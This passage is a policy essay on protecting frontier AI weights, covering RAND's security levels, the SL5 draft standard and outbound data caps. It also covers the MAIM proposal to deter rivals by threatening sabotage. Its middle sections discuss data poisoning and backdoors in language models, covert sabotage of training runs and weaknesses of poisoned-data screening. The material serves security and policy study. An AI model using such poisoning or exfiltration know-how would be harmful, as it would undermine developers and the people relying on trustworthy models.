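RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others claimed that no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. Both views imply that SL5 would be a waste of money.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national-security community. It also thought off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

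Strong defences can help even though they sometimes fail, as they did at Natanz, where attackers got past an air gap, and at American intelligence agencies. Top-priority operations are rare, so a defence that only such an operation could beat would still protect against most attacks. A defence that eventually fails can also delay the theft until the model is out of date.

The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. They argued heatedly over limits on how fast data can leave a system. Supporters thought the limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while critics thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

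Confidential computing was one measure with overwhelming support. It uses hardware to shield data from the rest of the computer while a chip processes it. In mid-2024, RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not ready for everyday use.

### The level developers have reached

There is little public evidence of how secure the leading developers are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, describes them as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. That fits the aim of at least one of them, Anthropic, which wrote its ASL-3 security standard to cover criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, but not state programmes that target the company specifically.

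Other evidence suggests that SL3 is generous. The same essay describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. SL3 should stop outsiders from exploiting an insider's access. But the incident does not show that the model's weights were exposed, because people can use a model without being able to copy its weights.

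In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2. The speaker expected developers to scale this back, so it may have become rarer since. Overall, the evidence suggests that SL3 is closer to what developers aim for than to what they reliably achieve.

According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, even current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5. The task force wrote the SL5 draft and has an interest in showing that more work is needed, but RAND made a similar assessment in 2024.

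Better evidence would require developers to disclose more. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends bringing AI data centres under a forthcoming federal rule on reporting cyber incidents, or setting up voluntary intelligence sharing instead. But developers could report only the attacks they had noticed, and they are least likely to notice attacks by the most capable states.

### The SL5 draft

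*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first version of the standard. The task force behind it began in March 2025 as a non-profit effort and is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

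The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds stricter settings and guidance, so an organisation that already uses the catalogue can see what is new. The draft covers 43 controls in ten families. The two largest families, which deal with protecting communications and managing suppliers, contain 20 of them.

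Version 0.1 includes only what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It leaves most existing high-security controls to later versions, so a developer that met all 43 controls in version 0.1 would still not have reached SL5. The aim is for developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The date reflects when the task force thinks the incentive to attack will rise. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. A model that can do AI research could speed up its owner's work on the next model, which gives a rival state more reason to steal it or sabotage the project. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably reach its thresholds for automated research before any developer reaches SL5.

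**Buildings.** Any computer that can reach protected models must be inside a "Red Zone", a space built to rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, which would make it harder to lend someone a badge, as prosecutors said Ding did. Phones and other wireless devices are forbidden.

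Shielding around the zone keeps electromagnetic signals in, and the computers that hold the weights also need shielded racks that weaken the signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. These rules are much stricter than ordinary data centres need. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats sites that train frontier models as a separate class, because they hold an unprecedented concentration of valuable equipment and data. The building rules are mainly for keeping out spies and intruders, and would do little against drones.

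The chips that run protected models have to protect those models even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Each chip needs its own secret key and must reject unsigned code, control which parts of its memory the rest of the computer can read, and encrypt the data it exchanges with other chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for some of this, and commercial chipmakers do not claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks.

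An attacker may also be able to leak data by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. Chip makers have to design these protections in before production, so developers need to ask for them years in advance.

The chips would accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. This keeps out an intruder's firmware, but the developer has to trust the manufacturer and anyone who could steal or demand its signing key. A licence-based off switch would also need a secret key in each chip and firmware the owner cannot change. The features that protect an American developer could therefore make a Chinese buyer more suspicious.

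**Staff.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company rescreens them every 13 to 18 months, more often at higher levels. People at the middle level must report foreign contacts, and people at the top level face restrictions after they leave. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must always be present there. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people.

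Repeated checks and monitoring matter because an employee's motives can change. Screening Ding before Google hired him might have found nothing, since the conduct he was convicted of began while he was working there. But a private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues say developers may need government help and leave open whether private screening could ever be enough.

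The SL5 network has no connection to the internet. Buildings in different places can share it through encrypted links, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The protected models run in isolated areas of the network called "weight enclaves". Each enclave must fit in one building, and its chips run only code that the developer has tested and signed.

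Customers could not use a protected model over the internet, because the network has no public services. The draft is mainly meant for a company that gains more from having its best model do AI research than from selling access to it. The rule would be very expensive for a company that needs to sell access to its best model.

The one-building rule also conflicts with spreading training over several sites, a possible defence against missiles. If two enclaves exchanged a two-terabyte update, the size of a trillion-parameter model, over a link limited to one megabyte a second, each exchange would take about 23 days, whereas large training runs normally combine updates after every step. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying encrypted drives between sites once a day, but they call the idea speculative and say training over several sites may prove infeasible.

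The draft lists other unanswered questions. Suitable chips may not be ready in time, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely companies can monitor employees. It is also unclear how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

Another open question is who should certify the buildings. The SL5 draft gives this job to the company's own security chief, who would have to resist any pressure from colleagues to approve a site quickly. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, and identified compliance checks and enforcement as two of the four foundations of a working system. The draft provides for neither outside inspectors nor penalties, so for now outsiders would have to rely largely on a developer's word that it meets the standard.

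### How an outbound cap protects weights

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave. An intruder who controls the software still cannot raise the limit. The draft does not set a figure, but an example with one terabyte of weights and a cap of one megabyte a second shows how the limit works:

- Time to copy the weights = size ÷ speed
- 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds
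- 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Text is much smaller by comparison. At roughly four bytes per token, the same link could carry about 250,000 tokens per second, so the cap can slow a thief a great deal without much affecting employees who only need the model's answers.

The developer still has to notice the theft within those twelve days. RAND says that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, so twelve days looks short. To make the copying last a year, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 32 kilobytes, or 8,000 tokens, a second. A thief could also shrink the weights first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 usually makes a model somewhat worse, but it would cut the twelve days to about three. But a thief who used the link's full capacity would block legitimate traffic and probably attract attention. Using only a tenth of it, the thief would need nearly four months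 to copy the full terabyte.

The cap works much less well for a busy public service. If one enclave sent customers 50 million tokens a second, its link would have to carry 200 megabytes a second, fast enough for a terabyte to leave in under an hour and a half. RAND's experts may have disagreed about caps partly because they had different uses in mind. A low cap is practical for a model that a few thousand employees use, but it may not be for one with hundreds of millions of users.

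A cap also does little to protect know-how. Two thousand pages of files like the ones Ding took, as plain text at about 3,000 bytes a page, would pass through the link in six seconds.

### Why the cap does not stop corrupted data

An outbound cap does not limit incoming data. Developers could cap incoming data too, but this would hurt them far more than it would hurt a poisoner. The table applies a limit of one megabyte per second to the training data in two of the poisoning experiments, again assuming four bytes per token.

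| Data coming in | Tokens | Approximate size | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 250 poisoned documents | 420,000 | 1.7 megabytes | 2 seconds |
| Poison for the agent backdoor | 100 million | 400 megabytes | 7 minutes |
| All training text for the 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 1 terabyte | 12 days |

A thief needs to move most of a very large file out, while a poisoner needs to get only a small amount of text in. A dangerous backdoor would probably need more than the 250 poisoned documents, but even the 100 million tokens in the table would arrive in minutes.

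An air gap does not solve the problem either, because the developer deliberately carries the training data across it, along with any sabotage hidden in the data. Contractors unknowingly carried Stuxnet across the air gap at Natanz in a similar way.

Under the SL5 draft, all outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools screen it for poisoned data and other hostile content, and people review what the tools flag or cannot classify. The developer records which version of the screening tool checked each piece of data, so it can rescan old data when the tools improve.

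The weakness is in the screening. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", the attackers SL5 exists to stop. Human review helps mainly with data that the tools have already flagged. If a tool passes a subtly poisoned file as clean, a reviewer may never see it. A more sensitive tool would catch more poison but also flag more harmless files, and the draft lets developers review only a sample if too many files are flagged.

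Other parts of the draft do protect integrity. Signed code and firmware make it harder for an intruder to change a training program, and the two-person rule makes it harder for an insider to do so alone. RAND's 2024 report left integrity out of its scope, so a developer could meet its benchmarks and still train on poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to fill this gap with voluntary standards that match levels of integrity protection to the same classes of attacker. Such standards would clarify what developers should do, but a reliable detector has yet to be invented.

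### Two narrower approaches

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 data centers that only run finished models. These are easier to protect than a whole company because researchers do not need to change the model or try new code there. The design divides the computers into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal verification on the most important components, proving mathematically that each design meets its specification.

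RAND says developers could build these centres with proven technology. Its 2024 statement that SL5 was not possible referred to complete AI organisations, including those that train models and serve the public. The new centres would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so its confidence comes from analysis, not experience with a working centre.

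Such a centre could protect a model from theft or tampering after it arrived, but it could not repair a model that was already poisoned. A backdoor from training would still work there.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) takes a broader, less demanding approach. This NIST draft, SP 800-239, was open for public comment from 27 July to 25 September. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for threats that the guidance misses. It divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, data storage, outside access and management.

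NIST's draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the suppliers and the staff to related work, so it omits much of what a state would attack. It offers an analysis and basic recommendations rather than a level that a developer can claim to meet. Guo and Tomlinson also describe how AI data centres constantly bring in outside material, both for training and when a model looks up documents to answer a question. An SL5 network would have to pass all this material through its staging area, which could make a model that depends on current information much less useful.

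### The cost to research

RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Protecting know-how could be even more burdensome than protecting weights, because know-how is in people's heads as well as their files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the highest levels of protection for know-how could require isolated workplaces, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers who could work elsewhere might refuse these conditions.

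Safety research could suffer too. Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and activations to understand how it works, and under the SL5 draft they would have to do this inside a weight enclave. The draft bans interactive coding there, so they could not run a few lines, see the result and immediately try something else. If a researcher made 20 small changes in a day and each needed an hour of testing and signing, approving them would take two and a half working days.

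The outbound cap would also stop them from taking much data away to study. A model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers, at two bytes per number, generates two megabytes of activations for every token. Exporting the activations for a 1,000-word text, or about 1,330 tokens, would take around 44 minutes at one megabyte a second. Researchers would have to do the analysis inside the enclave and bring out only the results.

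Outside auditors would face the most trouble. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, only teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. An auditor in an SL5 building would need constant escorts and approval for every program. Measures against theft could therefore make it harder to discover that someone had already subverted the model.

One reply to this objection is that the strictest rules apply only to models above a capability threshold, which the developer sets. Much safety research, including most published work on backdoors and secret loyalties, uses smaller or openly available models. Researchers can also run code that has not passed full human review in confined parts of the wider SL5 network. These options cover much useful work, but researchers still need to examine the most capable models directly, because a small model may lack the behaviour they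 are looking for.

Better tools could reduce the conflict. RAND argues that well-designed interfaces would let people work with weights without being able to copy them. For example, a developer could approve a general analysis program once and let researchers change its settings freely. But a more flexible program might give an attacker more ways to leak data. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends agreed levels of access and shared security controls for outside evaluators. It also says that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluations. The SL5 draft has no comparable rule, and adding one would be sensible.

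Security can also directly improve safety, because anyone who steals a model's weights can remove many of its safeguards. Delaying some interpretability work may be worthwhile if it prevents such a theft. This argument is strongest for a model that could do serious harm if misused, and weak for one that is only slightly better than models anyone can download.

The task force wants developers to prepare the buildings, chips and screening systems now, so that they can switch to SL5 rules when the danger justifies it. Researchers could keep their present freedom until then, though their companies would have to pay for the preparations early. The plan depends on someone recognising the right moment at least six months ahead, and on a company that is racing its competitors then agreeing to slow down.

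A developer that switched alone would take on the burden while its rivals carried on as before. Anthropic has written that it would probably find some later safeguards, such as making its models highly robust against misuse by state-level attackers, "difficult or impossible" to achieve by itself. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to develop what SL5 needs. A shared programme could spread the cost of new chips and screening tools, and it could recruit security specialists with experience of foreign intelligence services, who are in short supply. Working under SL5 rules would remain a daily burden, so developers would still have a reason to wait for their competitors to go first.

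## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage

The SL5 draft describes how to keep the most capable states out of AI projects. Some strategists think the world would be safer if those states could still get in. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, rivals will sabotage its AI projects, and argue that fear of this sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because neither would survive it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

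### The argument for MAIM

The argument concerns superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and if it lost control of the system, everyone's survival would be at risk.
2. Rivals can detect such a project and disrupt it before it succeeds.
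3. Rivals would rather risk a conflict than accept either danger, so they will threaten to disrupt the project.
4. The leading state would rather hold back than lose its project or fight a war, so it will not try for dominance.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja (2025) defend the first two steps in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argue that a state with superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. They think the most likely route to this is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They also think such a project would be easy to disrupt, because its data centres would be too big and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply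 of the best chips for months or years.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a leading state would get so far ahead. They put China about six months behind the United States in 2025 and note that it could probably steal an American model. An adversary could also protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back. A reader replied beneath the essay that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. That is possible, but it requires a sudden jump. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written at RAND in early 2026, Mazarr instead expects many small steps, with faster progress in some fields than others. Even a brilliant AI scientist would have to wait for experiments and factories.

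The third step depends only on what governments believe about this. Mazarr accepts that a government that expected a sudden jump might attack even if none was coming.

### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures against a rival's project, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Learning what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable |
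| Covert sabotage | Tampering with a training run so that the model turns out mediocre |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at the data centre |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

They compare the covert sabotage to Stuxnet and treat physical attacks as a last resort. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down. David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* that it also lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough. He wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier AI development.

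Several other proposals are meant to prevent a mistaken or excessive attack. Rivals would discuss which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond to them. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would let each other verify what their computers were doing, for example through chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections. They would also avoid protecting their projects so well that a rival could no longer stop them.

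Wildeford and Delaney complain that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as both. They predict that states will be tempted to sabotage a bid for superintelligence whatever anyone advises, and they recommend the ladder and the inspections to make that temptation less dangerous. A critic can therefore accept the prediction but think the recommendations would make things worse.

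### When an attack would be worth the risk

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe deterrence as convincing a would-be attacker that an attack would cost more than it gained. The same comparison applies to a state deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project. It should attack if

*pL* > *C* + *R*

where *p* is the chance that the attack works, *L* is the loss it would avert, *C* is what the attack costs to carry out, and *R* is the retaliation to expect, meaning the chance of retaliation times the harm it would do.

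Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values the loss from a rival's dominance at 1,000 units and estimates that a cyberattack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. The attack costs 20 units and carries a 30 per cent chance of retaliation that would cost another 600. The left side is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 and the right side is 20 + 0.3 × 600 = 200, so the state should attack.

That calculation assumes the state is certain that its rival is about to achieve dominance. If it puts the probability at *q*, the loss it can expect to avert is only *q* × 1,000:

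| Probability that the threat is real | Expected benefit of attacking | Cost plus expected retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 200 | Attack |
| 40% | 200 | 200 | Break even |
| 10% | 50 | 200 | Hold back |

Doubt about the rival's progress therefore favours restraint in this example, but the effect depends on how bad the state thinks dominance would be. If it valued the loss at 10,000 units, the break-even probability would fall from 40 per cent to 4 per cent, and it would attack on a mere suspicion. This is awkward for MAIM, because the more its supporters persuade governments that superintelligence threatens their survival, the less evidence those governments will want before they attack.

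### Whether rivals can see each other's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would often misjudge how close a rival was to superintelligence. They would watch chips, computing power and data centres, although a better algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. American analysts might also see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Spying more aggressively would help, but it would also create suspicion, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress can also help the spying country catch up.

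Assessing an AI model from outside a data centre is harder than nuclear inspection was, because no instrument can measure from there how dangerous the model is. Fujimoto and Benz describe how a treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a project that it cannot detect without those inspections. The state could use a different threat to make the rival open its data centres, but states tend to resist blackmail.

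Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, even without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility. They are right that the problem would exist anyway, but under MAIM a state that misread its rival could start a conflict, while a government that had ruled out pre-emptive sabotage could make the same mistake without attacking. Their reply therefore works only if states would resort to sabotage even without MAIM.

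The value of visibility depends on how fast the rival is moving. In the earlier example, suppose the state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the threat is real. Attacking now has an expected benefit of 250 and a cost of 200, for a net gain of 50. The state could instead wait for a conclusive inspection. If the threat were false, the state would not need to attack. If it were real, the state could attack for a net gain of 300, unless the rival had already finished. If *m* is the chance that a real project finishes first, waiting is worth 0.5 × (1 − *m*) × 300, which is more than the 50 from attacking now as long as *m* is below two-thirds.

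Waiting is therefore the better choice unless the rival would probably finish first. Abecassis notes that some researchers think a recursion could move too quickly for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. A recursion that slow would leave time for an inspection, but if it took only days, a frightened government would have good reason to attack before it knew the facts.

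Arnold adds that a state may strike first if it expects its rival to attack, and that the rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike even earlier.

### Red lines that a rival could cross gradually

A red line is a limit that a state says its rival must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation without human help, which they think would clearly justify disruption.

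Deterrence is difficult because a developer can automate its research gradually. Abecassis compares this to slicing a salami, since no single slice seems worth fighting over. A company might hand over half of its research to AI in one year, three-quarters the next and nearly all a year later. Even if OpenAI gets the automated researchers it expects, people will probably supervise them at first. A rival would have to decide how much human involvement was too little, and then find out how much the developer still had.

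An earlier red line would leave more time to respond but would also forbid more useful work. A model that is good at programming will tend to be good at AI research too, so a ban on models with dangerous research ability could cover ordinary commercial products. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after the main training run. Abecassis therefore prefers a limit on something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or how many are kept in one place. Such a limit would be easier to enforce, but it would delay many of AI's benefits along with its dangers.

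Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with a vague threshold and clarify it through regular talks.

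Vague threats can work, but the grid example is weaker than it looks. Rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, such as having nothing to gain from attacking it in peacetime. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. With an AI project, a rival might also be unsure whether anyone had crossed the line.

### Damage that a developer can repair

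Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay a determined state but not stop it, since developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint. He notes that even Stuxnet hit only a small part of its target, and AI chips in different buildings, run by different companies, would be harder to hit all at once. In the strategic war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly and both keep advancing, but more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample.

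Physical attacks would do more damage, but Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were still mostly out of service six months after Iran's strikes, which suggests that rebuilding can take long enough to matter in a close race. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But an attacker might set back a leading project by hitting only a handful of sites, because much of the computing is in a few very large ones.

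A related objection is that the threat gives the leading state too little reason to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that the state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival destroys it, so it might as well continue and take its chances.

This can be written as an inequality too. Let *G* be what the state would gain from superintelligence, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *K* any further harm it would suffer, beyond losing the project. Counting a voluntary halt as zero, the state should race if

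(1 − *s*)*G* > *sK*

If the further harm, *K*, is zero, racing is better whenever sabotage has any chance of failing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *G* is 1,000. If sabotage works half the time, *K* must exceed 1,000 to deter the state. If it works nine times in ten, *K* need only exceed about 111. A threat to only delay the project must therefore come with a severe penalty, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks adding such a penalty would make MAIM much more dangerous. He also notes that governments tend to avoid large risks, so the prospect of losing an enormous investment might deter them even when racing is better by this calculation.

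Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful even if it failed to stop a rival's project. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose a less dangerous method to avoid provoking an attack. If it kept ignoring warnings, other states would know that its intentions were hostile. These are real benefits, but they amount to slowing a race, which is less than the original claim that no power would dare to try for a monopoly.

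### The risk of escalation

A state that sabotages a rival's AI has to consider how the rival will respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. *R* in the first inequality could then be so large that no attack would be worthwhile, and the United States would have no reason to believe China's threat of sabotage.

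Mazarr and his RAND colleagues worry that both sides would instead take the threats seriously. Each would study the other's laboratories "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misunderstanding could set off an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

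Hendrycks and Khoja blame superintelligence itself for these dangers. In their view, a state that pursues total dominance is the aggressor, and rivals who threaten its project are defending themselves. They expect other governments to accept this view as they learn what is at stake. They also argue that an agreed ladder of measures would reduce the danger, because a state that knew what each one meant would be less likely to mistake a warning for the start of a war.

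A ladder could reduce misunderstandings, but it does not make the threats credible. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of the power grid counts against them. If fear of nuclear retaliation has kept rivals from attacking American infrastructure, it should also make them reluctant to disable the power plant next to an American data centre, which is one of the open cyberattacks on MAIM's ladder.

In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney wrote that the world regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Less than a year later Iran hit two Amazon data centres with drones, so this taboo is weaker than they supposed. But Iran was already at war, struck in neighbouring countries rather than on American soil, and did not claim to be stopping an AI project. The strikes therefore did not test whether one nuclear power would attack another's territory to stop an AI project, how the victim would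 respond, or whether the threat alone would have made the victim hold back.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back, and the counterattack will almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons also do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly lacks the obvious line, the visible attack, the known attacker and the shared understanding, and that the other three conditions are uncertain.

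Hendrycks and Khoja say this applies the wrong test. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it acts before a rival's project succeeds. MAIM does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the victim does not need to know who sabotaged its project. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

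The reply is right that several of the seven conditions matter only for retaliation, but it gives up much of what made the Cold War comparison reassuring. Mazarr argues that the Cold War rivals avoided direct war because neither could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Iran is also a poor guide to what would happen between the United States and China, because it had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

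The claim about attribution is only partly convincing. A developer may hold back because it expects sabotage, even if it will never learn who was responsible. But covert sabotage is meant to look like an ordinary failure, and a developer that blames its own engineers for a disappointing model has not been warned. Covert attacks can slow a rival, but to send the warning Hendrycks and Khoja want, the attacker has to reveal that there was an attack, which gives up some of the secrecy that kept the attacker safe.

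### How China sees the race

The published debate about MAIM is mostly American, though the idea can work only if Chinese leaders also believe in it. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts as of early 2026 did not see a moment of severe strategic disadvantage approaching. They thought the competition was gradual, and that spreading AI and putting it to practical use mattered as much as having the best model. They also thought openly available models could win China lasting influence abroad.

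This is a second-hand summary of what experts think, and China's leaders may privately disagree. If it is accurate, MAIM was not yet operating. A government that does not expect a rival's AI to threaten its survival has little reason to risk a war over it. The United States would therefore face no Chinese threat of sabotage, however vulnerable its data centres were.

Chinese views could change after a dramatic American advance. Hendrycks and Khoja plausibly assume that Chinese analysts are as aware of AI's strategic importance as American analysts are. But an analyst can consider AI very important without expecting it to be suddenly decisive.

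### The conflict with strong security

If the ability to sabotage a rival keeps the peace, a project that nobody can sabotage threatens it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. They still want developers to keep models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that security under such a regime would have to be strong enough to stop non-state groups but weak enough for states to observe and sabotage each other's projects.

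On RAND's scale, that is roughly SL3. The higher levels are meant to keep states out, so they would remove the vulnerability that MAIM requires. This makes it hard to combine MAIM with those higher levels for the most advanced projects.

Keeping a project at SL3 would carry serious risks, because an intruder who can degrade a training run may also be able to steal the weights or plant a backdoor. Nothing in MAIM ensures that a state would use its access only to slow the project down. A stolen model could spread further, although one reader of Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that theft could count as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. A backdoor would be worse than theft, since it could give the attacker the kind of advantage MAIM is supposed to prevent.

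The vulnerability might not be mutual either. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. If so, China could use covert methods more easily than the United States could. An agreement to limit security would not easily fix this, because a company could improve its access controls without any outsider noticing, whereas a large missile-defence system is hard to hide.

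Strong security could nevertheless create dangers that its supporters tend to overlook. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

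The first inequality shows how this could happen. The example below again uses invented numbers, with a loss of 1,000 units and no doubt that the threat is real.

| Defences | Attack | Chance of success | Expected benefit | Cost plus expected retaliation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Cyberattack | 50% | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Weak | Missile strike | 80% | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| Strong against hackers only | Cyberattack | 10% | 100 | 200 | −100 |
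| Strong against hackers only | Missile strike | 80% | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| Strong against both | Cyberattack | 10% | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| Strong against both | Missile strike | 50% | 500 | 700 | −200 |

If the developer's defences are weak, the rival chooses a cyberattack. If the developer secures only its networks, a missile strike becomes the rival's best option. If the developer also disperses and protects its data centres, neither attack is worthwhile. The second case is the most dangerous in this example, and the SL5 draft would leave a developer there because its building rules would do little against missiles.

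Some RAND researchers want strong defences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the whole American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, so that a rival would gain little from trying. Mazarr would do the same by hiding, dispersing and defending data centres. He would also add a formal promise not to attack China's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

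Their proposals avoid having to keep AI projects deliberately weak, but protecting the largest data centres from missiles would take years, and a rival that feared American dominance might attack before the work was finished. Even then, the rival would have to rely on American promises not to misuse superintelligence, which Hendrycks and Khoja think no government would trust. Mazarr answers that AI will advance too gradually for either side to gain absolute power. If he is right, strong security is clearly the better policy, but if a sudden jump is possible, better security alone would not remove the danger that MAIM's supporters have identified.

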